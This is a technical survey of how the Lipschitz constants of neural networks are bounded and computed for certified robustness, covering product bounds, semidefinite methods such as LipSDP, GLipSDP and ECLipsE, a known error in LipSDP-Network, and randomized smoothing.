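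Scaman and Virmaux (2018) write in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that, to their knowledge, Szegedy and colleagues gave the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues seem to have reached it independently of control theory, since none of their 13 references concerns control and their name for the layer constants, "frame bounds", comes from harmonic analysis. But they used Parseval's formula to find the norm of a convolution, as control engineers do to find the gain of a linear filter, and in both cases the answer is a peak over frequencies.

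Other calculations gave even larger products. Scaman and Virmaux obtained 36 million for AlexNet with different weights, and *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports about 10¹³ for GoogleNet, a deeper classifier, up to its last convolutional layer. The bound still serves as a baseline in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026), which calls it LipNaive.

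### From a constant to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier's vector of scores F has Lipschitz constant at most L in the Euclidean norm, and let m be its margin at an input x. Then no perturbation shorter than

r = m / (√2 L)

changes the predicted class.

To prove this, let y be the predicted class and j any other class. A perturbation δ changes their scores by some amounts a and b, so it changes the lead of y over j by a − b. Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²),

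|a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 |F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ √2 L |δ|.

The lead was at least m, so it stays positive if √2 L|δ| < m. This holds for every class j, so y keeps the highest score.

With a margin of 3, the certified radius is 2.12 for L = 1 and 0.042 for L = 50. For the product of 793,000, it is less than 0.000003. On a 28-by-28-pixel image, a perturbation of length 2.12 has a root-mean-square size of 0.076 per pixel. That is larger than the 0.058 that Szegedy and colleagues used to fool their small digit classifier.

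The factor √2 is necessary in general. If the two scores are the two coordinates of the input, then L = 1 and the margin at (3, 0) is 3. The nearest tie is at (1.5, 1.5), which is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 away. Brau and colleagues also state the theorem for other norms. In the maximum norm the factor is 2, because one score can fall by L|δ| while the other rises by the same amount.

A large margin alone does not guarantee a large radius, because multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the theorem, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), about 103. A Lipschitz-bounded classifier certified a radius of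 about 0.24 around the same image.

Looking at the output layer more closely can improve the radius. Let h(x) be the output of the last hidden layer, with Lipschitz constant at most L_h, and let v_j be the output weights for class j. The difference between scores y and j depends on the input only through (v_y − v_j)·h(x), so its constant is at most |v_y − v_j| L_h. The certified radius becomes the smallest value over j of

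(F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / (|v_y − v_j| L_h).

This radius is never smaller than the one obtained from L = ‖V‖L_h, where V is the matrix with rows v_j, because |v_y − v_j| is at most √2‖V‖. It can be much larger. For example, if two classes have output weights (10, 1) and (10, −1), the margin is 3 and L_h = 1, then the spectral norm of V is 14.1 and the radius obtained from it is 0.15. The difference of the weights is (0, 2), which has length 2 and gives a radius of 1.5. The radius from ‖V‖ is smaller because ‖V‖ includes the shared weight of 10, which changes both scores equally and so cannot change the predicted class.

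A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may be wrong. A network that is confidently wrong about an image can certify a large radius around its mistake, and a classifier that gives every image the same label has an infinite radius everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and certifies the required radius for 600 of those and for 50 of its errors. Its certified robust accuracy is 60%. The share of images that it classifies correctly and that no allowed perturbation can change may be higher, because a certificate can be too cautious. (This assumes that L is a true upper bound. Software that underestimates it overstates every radius.)

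### Why the product bound is loose

A network with two hidden neurons can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its input weights are (1, −1) and its output weights are (1, 1). The Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1, but each weight matrix has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2.

The network could reach the product bound of 2 only if both layers amplified the same change by √2. The output layer does this only when both hidden neurons change by equal amounts in the same direction. But when x moves from 3 to 3.1, the first neuron's output rises by 0.1 and the second's stays at zero. The product bound doesn't account for which changes one layer can pass to the next. The semidefinite program LipSDP gives the exact Lipschitz constant here, which is 1.

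The slack in the product bound multiplies with depth. Feeding |x| into another copy of the same network returns |x| again, so a chain of ten copies still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Scaman and Virmaux explain the general case with the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. In any region where the same neurons stay active, a ReLU network is linear, with the matrix

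W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁.

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the network's Jacobian over all regions. It equals the product bound only if each layer's most amplified output direction, after passing through D, lines up with the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Switching neurons on and off can only partly align the two. If both directions are random and the layer is very wide, the best choice of D carries about 1/π of a signal along the first direction into the second. If each layer strongly amplifies a single random direction, the product bound for five linear layers is therefore about π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large. This is an idealised estimate, because trained weights are not random.

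They also measured the slack on ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on two-dimensional data, where a grid search over the inputs comes close to the true constant.

| Layers | Product bound | Grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

*Parseval Networks* (2017) warns that a network's constant can grow exponentially with its depth. In these networks, however, the constant grew by a factor of less than 3, and nearly all the growth in the bound came from the bound becoming looser. Scaman and Virmaux reduced the last bound to 2,463 with SeqLip, which treats neighbouring layers in pairs and searches for the worst D between them. That is still 144 times the grid-search value. For larger networks they use a greedy search, and *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for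 Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) points out that the result may be too low to be an upper bound.

### Computing the constant exactly

For a small network, one could list every pattern of active and inactive neurons, discard those that no input produces, and take the largest spectral norm. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two linear layers, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. They showed that an exact algorithm could also be used to maximise a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

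*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, for networks with three linear layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the Lipschitz constant within any factor, however large. This is because any such approximation would determine whether the constant is zero. If f is a two-layer network without biases, then max(0, f(x)) has Lipschitz constant zero exactly when f is never positive, and deciding whether f is ever positive is NP-hard.

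Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, asked whether the Lipschitz constant is easier to compute for a simpler kind of network. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are non-negative, as in the network for |x|. With two layers, we can rescale the output weights to 1. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest vector we can get by adding any subset of the neurons' input weight vectors. For |x|, these vectors are the numbers 1 and −1. Their possible sums are 0, 1 and −1, so the constant is 1.

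It is enough to check the sums at the corners of a certain polytope, which has on the order of n^(d−1) corners for n neurons and d inputs. For 300 neurons and two inputs, that is at most 600 corners, but for an image with 784 pixels there are far too many to check. Das and colleagues proved that no algorithm can be essentially faster than this enumeration, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Their result settled a question posed in 2025. Other groups, and an AI system in the Euclidean case, solved it independently at about the same time.

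These results concern the hardest networks of each kind, and trained ones may be easier. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) presents an exact method, LipMIP. It represents each neuron's state by a 0-or-1 variable and describes the network's output and gradient by linear inequalities in these and other variables. A standard solver for mixed-integer programs then finds the largest gradient. LipMIP took about 69 seconds on average for a network with 60 hidden neurons that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s.

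*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends LipBaB, another exact method, from ReLU networks to any continuous piecewise linear network, including those with activations that sort their inputs. The algorithm divides the input space into polyhedra, computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in each, and repeatedly splits the polyhedron with the largest bound. Once the network is linear on a polyhedron, its constant there is a matrix norm. The algorithm discards any polyhedron whose upper bound is below the largest value already found. The algorithm can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives valid upper and lower bounds.

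### Lower bounds from sampled gradients

The norm of the Jacobian at any point where the network is differentiable is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Evaluating it at many random inputs takes little compute, even for large networks. But a certificate divides the margin by L, so it needs an upper bound, and sampling can't provide one, however many points it uses. For example, the network 100·max(0, x) − 100·max(0, x − 0.001) has slope 100 between 0 and 0.001 and slope 0 everywhere else. A thousand uniformly random points between −0.5 and 0.5 have a 37% chance of all missing the steep part, which would make the estimate zero.

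Jordan and Dimakis used their exact values to test other methods. The first network in the table is the one for ones and sevens, with inputs restricted to within 0.1 of an image in the maximum norm. The second was trained on synthetic data and has ten inputs, each between 0 and 1.

| Method | Result | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound | −42% | −33% |
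| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0% | 0% |
| LipMIP without the 0-or-1 restriction | Upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| Product bound | Upper bound | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz constant by applying extreme value statistics to sampled gradients. Its estimate for the digits was 37% too low, which would make the certified radius 59% larger than the true constant gives. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP and the product bound, because they apply to the Euclidean constant over all inputs, while the exact values are for the maximum norm and a limited region.

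Sampled gradients are useful for judging upper bounds. If an upper bound is 12 and some gradient has norm 10, further work can reduce the bound by at most a sixth. Splittgerber also uses them to choose a good starting value for the search. Software can compute the wrong gradient where part of the network has a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and PyTorch computes its slope at zero as 2, although the true slope is 1. They prove that this problem affects only a negligible set of networks, so small random changes to the weights would almost certainly remove it.

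### Local constants and other norms

The global Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs, including pairs that look nothing like real data. A local constant covers only the pairs in a given region, such as a ball around one image. For example, a layer with two neurons, max(0, 10x₁ − 20) and max(0, x₂), has a global constant of 10. But the first neuron is zero until x₁ exceeds 2, so the local constant is 1 within any ball around the origin of radius at most 2.

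A local constant certifies a radius by the same formula, as long as the radius stays within the region where that constant holds. With a margin of 3, a global constant of 50 certifies a radius of 0.042. If the local constant is 5 within a distance of 0.5 from the input, the certified radius rises to 0.42. If the local constant is 1 within that distance, the formula gives 2.12, but the certified radius is only 0.5 because the constant may be larger farther out.

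Local Lipschitz constants have to be recomputed for each input, unlike a global bound. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) derives formulas for a linear layer followed by ReLU. In its experiments, the bounds grew with the size of the ball of inputs considered and approached the layer's spectral norm. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) combines such formulas into bounds for whole networks, keeping track of neurons whose output stays at zero. The method takes little enough computation to run on AlexNet and the larger classifier VGG-16, and its bounds are tighter than global ones.

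The Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm used to measure changes in the input. For a single score w·x, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the length of w. Under the maximum norm, the constant is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because the worst perturbation moves every pixel by the full amount. With 784 weights of 1/28 each, the first constant is 1 and the second is 28. With a single weight of 1 and all others zero, both are 1.

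Fazlyab and colleagues give inequalities for converting between norms. A vector's Euclidean length is at most √d times its largest entry in absolute value, so a Euclidean radius of 2.12 on a 784-pixel image also guarantees a radius of 2.12/28 = 0.076 in the maximum norm. This conversion gives the exact radius for the first of the two scores above but a radius 28 times too small for the second, so it is better to bound the Lipschitz constant directly in the maximum norm.

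### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without bounding its Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. This procedure defines a new classifier, and Brau and colleagues explain that its certificate is also a Lipschitz bound.

Let p(x) be the probability that x gets a particular label after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to it, and let Ψ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then the score Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original classifier. A classifier with a straight boundary attains this bound. At a distance t inside the boundary, noise leaves the label unchanged with probability Ψ(t/σ), so the score is t/σ, which changes by exactly 1/σ per unit of distance from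 the boundary.

If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common labels, the difference between their scores has a constant of at most 2/σ. Dividing the margin by this constant gives the certified radius

r = (σ/2) (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 1.16.

Because the noise alone determines the constant, the method works for a network of any size or design. But the probabilities are estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, and large radii need many samples. With only two labels, a radius of 4σ requires p_A to be about 0.99997. Establishing this with 99.9% confidence takes about 218,000 noisy copies of the input, all with the same label. A bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant avoids this uncertainty and gives a certificate after a single evaluation of the network.

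### Attention

The product bound requires every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Standard dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, does not have one. Its input is a sequence of vectors called tokens, each representing a piece of text or a patch of an image. For each token, attention computes a weighted average over the sequence, with weights that depend on dot products between tokens.

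A sequence of three one-dimensional tokens, 0, 100 and −100, shows the problem when all the layer's weight matrices are 1. The output for the first token, x₁, is then an average of the tokens xⱼ with weights proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). Since x₁ = 0, the three weights are equal and the output is 0. If x₁ changes to 0.01, the weights become 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, and the output becomes 57.5, which is 5,750 times the change in the input. If 1,000 and −1,000 replace 100 and −100, and x₁ changes by 0.001, the ratio is 575,000.

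Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs because it multiplies the input by itself, as x² does. Luo and colleagues credit the general proof to a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues. Since the product bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, a transformer with standard attention has no finite product bound over all inputs.

If the inputs are bounded, attention has a finite local constant. Luo and colleagues quote a bound for inputs within a distance R of zero:

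√3 ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

Here n is the number of tokens, W_V is the matrix applied to the tokens before averaging, and A combines the matrices used in the dot products. For large R, the bound grows with R² and with the square root of n. With 1,000 tokens and the norms of W_V and A equal to 1, it is about 122 for R = 1 and 11,000 for R = 10. These values are for a single attention layer, and the product bound multiplies the bounds for all layers together.

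Pixel values have a limited range, so an image transformer can have a finite Lipschitz constant over all valid images. Inside the network, layer normalisation can keep the inputs to attention bounded by rescaling each token to a standard size. But Brau and colleagues note that the normalisation's gain grows without limit as the variance of a token's entries approaches zero. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded transformers therefore replace both the dot product and the normalisation.

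## Bounding the Lipschitz constant by semidefinite programming

The product bound is loose because it ignores which changes one layer can pass on to the next. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, recovers part of this information. It describes each activation by a quadratic inequality, as integral quadratic constraints do for the components of a feedback loop. It then uses a semidefinite program to search for the smallest Lipschitz bound that follows from these inequalities.

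### One hidden layer

Consider the network f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ applies the same activation function to every hidden neuron. If the network's input changes by a vector d, the input of neuron i changes by pᵢ, the i-th entry of W₁d, and its output changes by some amount qᵢ. When all slopes of the activation lie between 0 and 1, qᵢ is either zero or has the same sign as pᵢ, and it is never larger in size. Therefore

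qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by W₂q, where q is the vector of all the qᵢ. To prove that |W₂q| ≤ L|d|, multiply each neuron's inequality by 2tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 is a weight we are free to choose, and look for weights such that

|W₂q|² − L²|d|² + 2 Σ tᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0 for all vectors d and q.

The sum is at least zero for any change the network can produce. The first two terms together are therefore at most zero, so L is a valid Lipschitz bound.

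The condition also covers pairs of vectors d and q that the network cannot produce. This makes it stricter than necessary, but easy to test, because the left side is a quadratic function of d and q. It is never positive exactly when the matrix with block rows

(−L²I, W₁ᵀT) and (TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T)

is negative semidefinite, where T is the diagonal matrix of the weights. The entries depend linearly on L² and T, so minimising L² is a semidefinite program. For 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the matrix has 884 rows and the program has 101 unknowns.

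The result never exceeds the product bound ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖. If every weight equals ‖W₂‖², the left side of the condition is at most (‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖² − L²)|d|². This is zero when L = ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖, so the product bound always satisfies the condition.

For an activation with slopes between α and β, the inequality becomes (qᵢ − αpᵢ)(βpᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0. The tightest slope limits give the smallest bound. For one hidden layer of sigmoids, using β = 1 instead of β = 1/4 makes the bound four times as large.

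### Two networks solved by hand

The network for |x| has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), so p₁ = d and p₂ = −d. With both neuron weights equal to 1, the left side of the condition is

(q₁ + q₂)² − L²d² + 2q₁(d − q₁) + 2q₂(−d − q₂) = (1 − L²)d² − (d − q₁ + q₂)².

This is never positive if L = 1, so the program returns the exact Lipschitz constant.

Now change the output weights to (1, −1). The network computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which is simply x, so its Lipschitz constant is still 1. With both neuron weights equal to 2, the left side becomes

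(4 − L²)d² − (2d − q₁ + q₂)² − 2(q₁ + q₂)²,

which gives the bound L = 2. No other weights give a smaller one. The slope inequality holds for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity, and if we replace ReLU with the identity, the network computes x − (−x) = 2x. A bound that covers both activations cannot be below 2. In the |x| network the same replacement does no harm, because it gives x + (−x) = 0.

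More generally, LipSDP can never return less than ‖W₂W₁‖, the Lipschitz constant of the network with identity activations. Fazlyab and colleagues call this quantity, or its counterpart for deeper networks, the "naive lower bound" on the true constant. It is not always a lower bound for ReLU networks, since it equals 2 for the network that computes x, whose true constant is 1. For networks trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Fazlyab and colleagues found that their bounds nearly coincided with the naive bound, and concluded that they were close to the true constants. The agreement shows that the program could hardly do better using slope limits alone, but not how far a particular ReLU network's true constant falls below the bound.

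The search for weights can add slack of its own. Consider a network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons whose input weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, with no biases and all output weights equal to 1. Each vector, and the sum of any two, has length 1, while all three sum to zero. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, and it would remain 1 even if the neurons' slopes could take any values between 0 and 1. The best neuron weights, 1.5 each, give a bound of √1.125, or about 1.06, compared with 2.12 for the product bound. Megretski and Treil showed that the search adds no slack for signals that extend over time. Their argument delays one signal until another has died away, which is impossible for a single input vector because it has no time axis.

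### Deeper networks and the 2019 experiments

With several hidden layers, the program adds up the weighted inequalities of all of them. Let q₀ = d, and let q_k be the change in the output of hidden layer k. For a network with K linear layers, the condition is

|W_K q_{K−1}|² − L²|d|² + 2 Σ q_kᵀT_k(W_k q_{k−1} − q_k) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the hidden layers, k = 1 to K − 1. LipSDP-Neuron, the version described so far, has one weight per neuron. LipSDP-Layer saves time by using the same weight for a whole layer. A more ambitious version, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints that link pairs of neurons.

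Fazlyab and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers and test accuracies above 97%. LipSDP-Neuron gave lower bounds than CPLip, a method by Combettes and Pesquet whose computation grows exponentially with depth. Its bounds were also lower than SeqLip's estimates. In other experiments, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had lower bounds than ordinary ones, and networks with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, had higher bounds than networks with ReLU.

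The following run times are from a computer with nine processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 28 s | 18 s |
| 1 hidden layer, 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
| 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons, split | 136 s | 40 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, split | 708 s | 216 s |

Tripling the width of the single layer made LipSDP-Neuron take 26 times as long, so the time grew roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. The deep networks took much less time per neuron because the researchers split them into parts of five layers each, bounded each part separately, and multiplied the bounds. The parts can be bounded in parallel, but multiplying their bounds brings back the weakness of the product bound at every boundary between parts, and a network of 500 layers has 99 of these boundaries.

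### The error in LipSDP-Network

LipSDP-Network was supposed to be the most precise version. It relies on the fact that all neurons share one activation function φ. If two neurons receive the inputs u and v, then the slope from (u, φ(u)) to (v, φ(v)) also lies between 0 and 1. This is true, but it compares two neurons at one input to the network. A Lipschitz bound compares two inputs to the network, so LipSDP-Network applies the same inequality to the changes:

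(q₁ − q₂)((p₁ − p₂) − (q₁ − q₂)) ≥ 0.

This can fail, for example when the input of one ReLU neuron rises from −1 to 0 while the input of another rises from 0 to 0.5. The outputs change by q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 0.5, so the left side is −0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.5.

The proof shifts the activation so that each neuron's current input and output become zero, and then wrongly applies a result about neurons that share a function. Neurons with different inputs need different shifts, which can leave them with different functions. After the shift, the first neuron's function in the example above stays at zero for changes up to 1, while the second's rises immediately.

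Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error and gave a complete network as a counterexample. It has two tanh neurons and computes

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which stays within about 0.08 of the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. In their version of the network, both neurons have an input weight of −1, so p₁ = p₂, and the false inequality reduces to −(q₁ − q₂)² ≥ 0. This forces q₁ and q₂ to be equal. Since the output changes by q₂ − q₁, LipSDP-Network can then "prove" that the output never changes, and it accepts any positive Lipschitz bound, however small.

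An error in this direction is serious because it makes every certified radius too large. It does not affect LipSDP-Neuron or LipSDP-Layer, which use only the inequality for single neurons, so the MNIST comparison and the run times above remain valid. Among the 2019 experiments, it mainly undermines a test on a random network with 100 neurons, which recorded how the bound fell as more pairs of neurons were coupled.

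Some later work kept the coupled constraints. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) allowed weights that couple neurons up to a chosen distance τ apart in the list of all neurons. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) point out that the 2022 paper's results are valid only for τ = 0, which means no coupling. More recent papers state the theorem with diagonal weights. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) cite the counterexample as the reason.

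### Solving one layer at a time

In the condition for deep networks, each term involves at most two neighbouring layers. The large matrix therefore has non-zero blocks only on its diagonal and directly beside it. Xu and Sivaranjani use this structure to eliminate one layer after another, much as Gaussian elimination removes one unknown after another from a set of equations. For slopes between 0 and 1, the elimination starts with M₀ = I and continues with

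M_k = Λ_k − ¼Λ_k W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k,

where Λ_k contains the neuron weights of layer k, rescaled by a factor of 2/L². If every M_k is positive definite, then the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_K M_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ is a valid Lipschitz bound.

For given weights, this calculation is equivalent to testing the large matrix. The weights are hard to choose because those of one layer affect all later layers. Xu and Sivaranjani's method, ECLipsE, chooses them greedily by solving a small semidefinite program for each layer. Each program uses the next weight matrix but none after it. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, doesn't use any later weight matrices. It gives every neuron in layer k the weight 2/s, where s is the largest eigenvalue of W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ, so it needs no semidefinite program.

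On the |x| network, ECLipsE-Fast computes s = 2 and sets both weights to 1. The matrix M₁ then has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and the final bound is √2, or about 1.41. ECLipsE takes the output weights into account, chooses weights close to 2, and gets the exact Lipschitz constant, 1, up to rounding. Both bounds are at least as tight as the product bound.

Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that, for n hidden layers of m neurons each, the amount of computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the computation by 16 for LipSDP but only by 2 for the other two methods. Doubling the width still multiplies it by 16 for ECLipsE.

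LipDiff, another method from 2024, keeps the large matrix but avoids the standard solvers for semidefinite programs. It turns the matrix inequality into a penalty on an eigenvalue and reduces this penalty by gradient steps, using the same software that trains neural networks. Xu and Sivaranjani, who have a competing method, found that LipDiff returned up to 100 times the product bound on moderately large random networks, and between 10,000 and 1,000,000 times on networks with 50 layers. Other settings might have worked better. The product bound always satisfies the LipSDP condition, so these loose bounds must come from the optimisation, which presumably stopped far from the best weights.

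### Convolutional, pooling and residual layers

In principle, LipSDP can handle a convolutional layer if it is written as a very large fully connected one, but this quickly exhausts memory. A layer with 16 channels on a 14-by-14 image has 3,136 outputs, and each adds a row to the matrix.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, avoid this by treating the network as a time-varying system with one layer per time step. Their method, GLipSDP, measures the difference Δ_k between two signals after layer k by the quadratic function V_k = Δ_kᵀX_kΔ_k. It searches for positive semidefinite matrices X_k such that V_k never grows from one layer to the next. If V equals L²|d|² at the input and the squared change of the output at the end, L is a Lipschitz bound. This is the stored-energy argument of the bounded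 real lemma. In the |x| network, V after the hidden layer is (q₁ + q₂)², which never exceeds d².

A fully connected layer with weights W, followed by activations with slopes between 0 and 1, satisfies the requirement if some diagonal Λ makes the matrix with block rows

(X_{k−1}, −WᵀΛ) and (−ΛW, 2Λ − X_k)

positive semidefinite. There is one such inequality per layer, and the program solves them jointly instead of fixing the weights greedily. Pauli and colleagues prove that for fully connected networks this gives exactly the same bound as LipSDP. It does add the unknown entries of the matrices X_k, so the finest split is not always the fastest. For a network with 32 layers of 64 neurons, the quickest option was to treat the layers in four groups of eight.

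GLipSDP describes convolutions with the state-space form used in control theory, with the two directions across the image in place of time. It uses the same small matrix X at every pixel, so the size of the inequality depends on the number of channels and the filter size but not on the image size. For a 3-by-3 filter with 16 input and 16 output channels, followed by an activation, the matrix in the inequality has 96 rows.

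Using the same matrix everywhere makes the bound somewhat less precise, because the matrix cannot be adjusted at the image's edges and the analysis treats the image as part of an infinite grid. Pauli and colleagues tested two ways of bounding parts of the small classifier LeNet-5 separately and multiplying the results, and found that writing the convolutions as fully connected layers gave tighter bounds than the state-space description. Applying GLipSDP to the whole network gave a tighter bound than either.

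Pooling layers, which shrink an image by replacing each small block of pixels with its average or maximum, fit into the same scheme. For the maximum, X must be diagonal. Skip connections also benefit. Take the block x − max(0, x), which equals min(0, x) and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Adding the constants of its two branches gives 2. With a neuron weight of 1, the semidefinite condition is

(d − q)² − L²d² + 2q(d − q) = (1 − L²)d² − q² ≤ 0,

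which gives the exact value L = 1.

Some activations violate the slope restriction, such as MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs. MaxMin never increases the distance between two vectors, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. It can be built from ReLUs and a skip connection, but Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) show in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* that LipSDP then gives a bound of √2. The identity is again the cause, because replacing the ReLUs with identity functions turns the pair (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁), which can be √2 times as long.

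For MaxMin, which sorts pairs of neurons, two facts about sorting replace the slope inequality: it doesn't increase distances, and it preserves the sum of each pair. Suppose a network feeds x and −x into MaxMin and adds the two results, so the output is always zero. With only the first fact, the program returns a bound of 2. Adding the second lets it bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. A constraint that couples neurons is valid here because it comes from a property of the whole sorted pair.

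### Local bounds

Restricting the input to an interval away from zero can tighten the bound of 2 for the network that computes x. For x between 2 and 4, the first neuron is always active and the second never is. The changes are then q₁ = p₁ and q₂ = 0, and the program returns a bound of 1.

*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) turns this idea into a general method called Local-LipSDP. The method starts from a box of allowed inputs and calculates, layer by layer, an interval that contains each neuron's input. Each neuron then gets its own slope limits. For example, if the input of a tanh neuron stays between 1 and 2, its slope lies between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1. A ReLU neuron that might switch on or off within the box keeps the limits 0 and 1. The intervals widen as the box grows, and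 in experiments with random networks the local bound approached the global one as the box grew.

The box around an image must be at least as large as the certified radius, but the radius depends on the bound for the box. Hashemi and colleagues therefore search for a box size equal to the resulting certified radius. They tested an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons that they had trained with the convex-dual verification method of Wong and Kolter. For one image, the global bound of 14.4 was enough to certify that no change of up to 0.028 per pixel could alter the prediction. The local bound of 6.75 raised this limit to 0.059. The search requires solving several new semidefinite programs for every image.

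Polynomial optimisation can also give local bounds. It treats the slope of each activation as an unknown and writes the network's gradient as a polynomial in these unknowns. For the |x| network the gradient is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ lie between 0 and 1, so its size is at most 1. For deeper networks the polynomial contains products of slopes from different layers, and the methods bound its maximum through a series of relaxations that become more precise but need more computation. LiPopt, from 2020, does this for smooth activations, and LipOpt extends it to ReLU. Both rely on sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, to keep the problem small. Hashemi and colleagues report that Local-LipSDP compared well with LiPopt on a tanh network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

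### How large a network these methods can handle

The following results are from the two 2024 papers that introduced ECLipsE and GLipSDP. The first two networks have random weights. The other two are trained classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Method | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers of 1,000 neurons | ECLipsE-Fast | 16 s | Valid, but with no estimate of the true constant |
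| 50 layers of 300 neurons | ECLipsE | Over 30 min | None within the time limit |
| 18-layer residual network, 64 neurons per layer | GLipSDP | 229 s | 13.64 (product bound 25.97, lower bound 13.32) |
| 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | GLipSDP, in parts | 7.5 hours | 1,273 (product bound 2,057, lower bound 31) |

The residual network is the most encouraging case. The lower bound comes from actual pairs of inputs or gradients, so the true constant lies between 13.32 and 13.64. The semidefinite bound is therefore at most 2.4% too high. GLipSDP obtained this bound by handling all layers together. Bounding each block separately and multiplying the results raised the bound to 24.4, only slightly below the product bound.

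The CIFAR-10 classifier was too large for GLipSDP to analyze as a whole on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. The best upper bound from analyzing its parts separately is about 41 times the lower bound, though part of this gap may be because the search for a lower bound missed the worst inputs. LipLT, which uses no semidefinite program, gave a tighter bound of 787. With a margin of 3, a Lipschitz constant of 1,273 certifies a radius of 0.0017, which is too small to be of much practical use.

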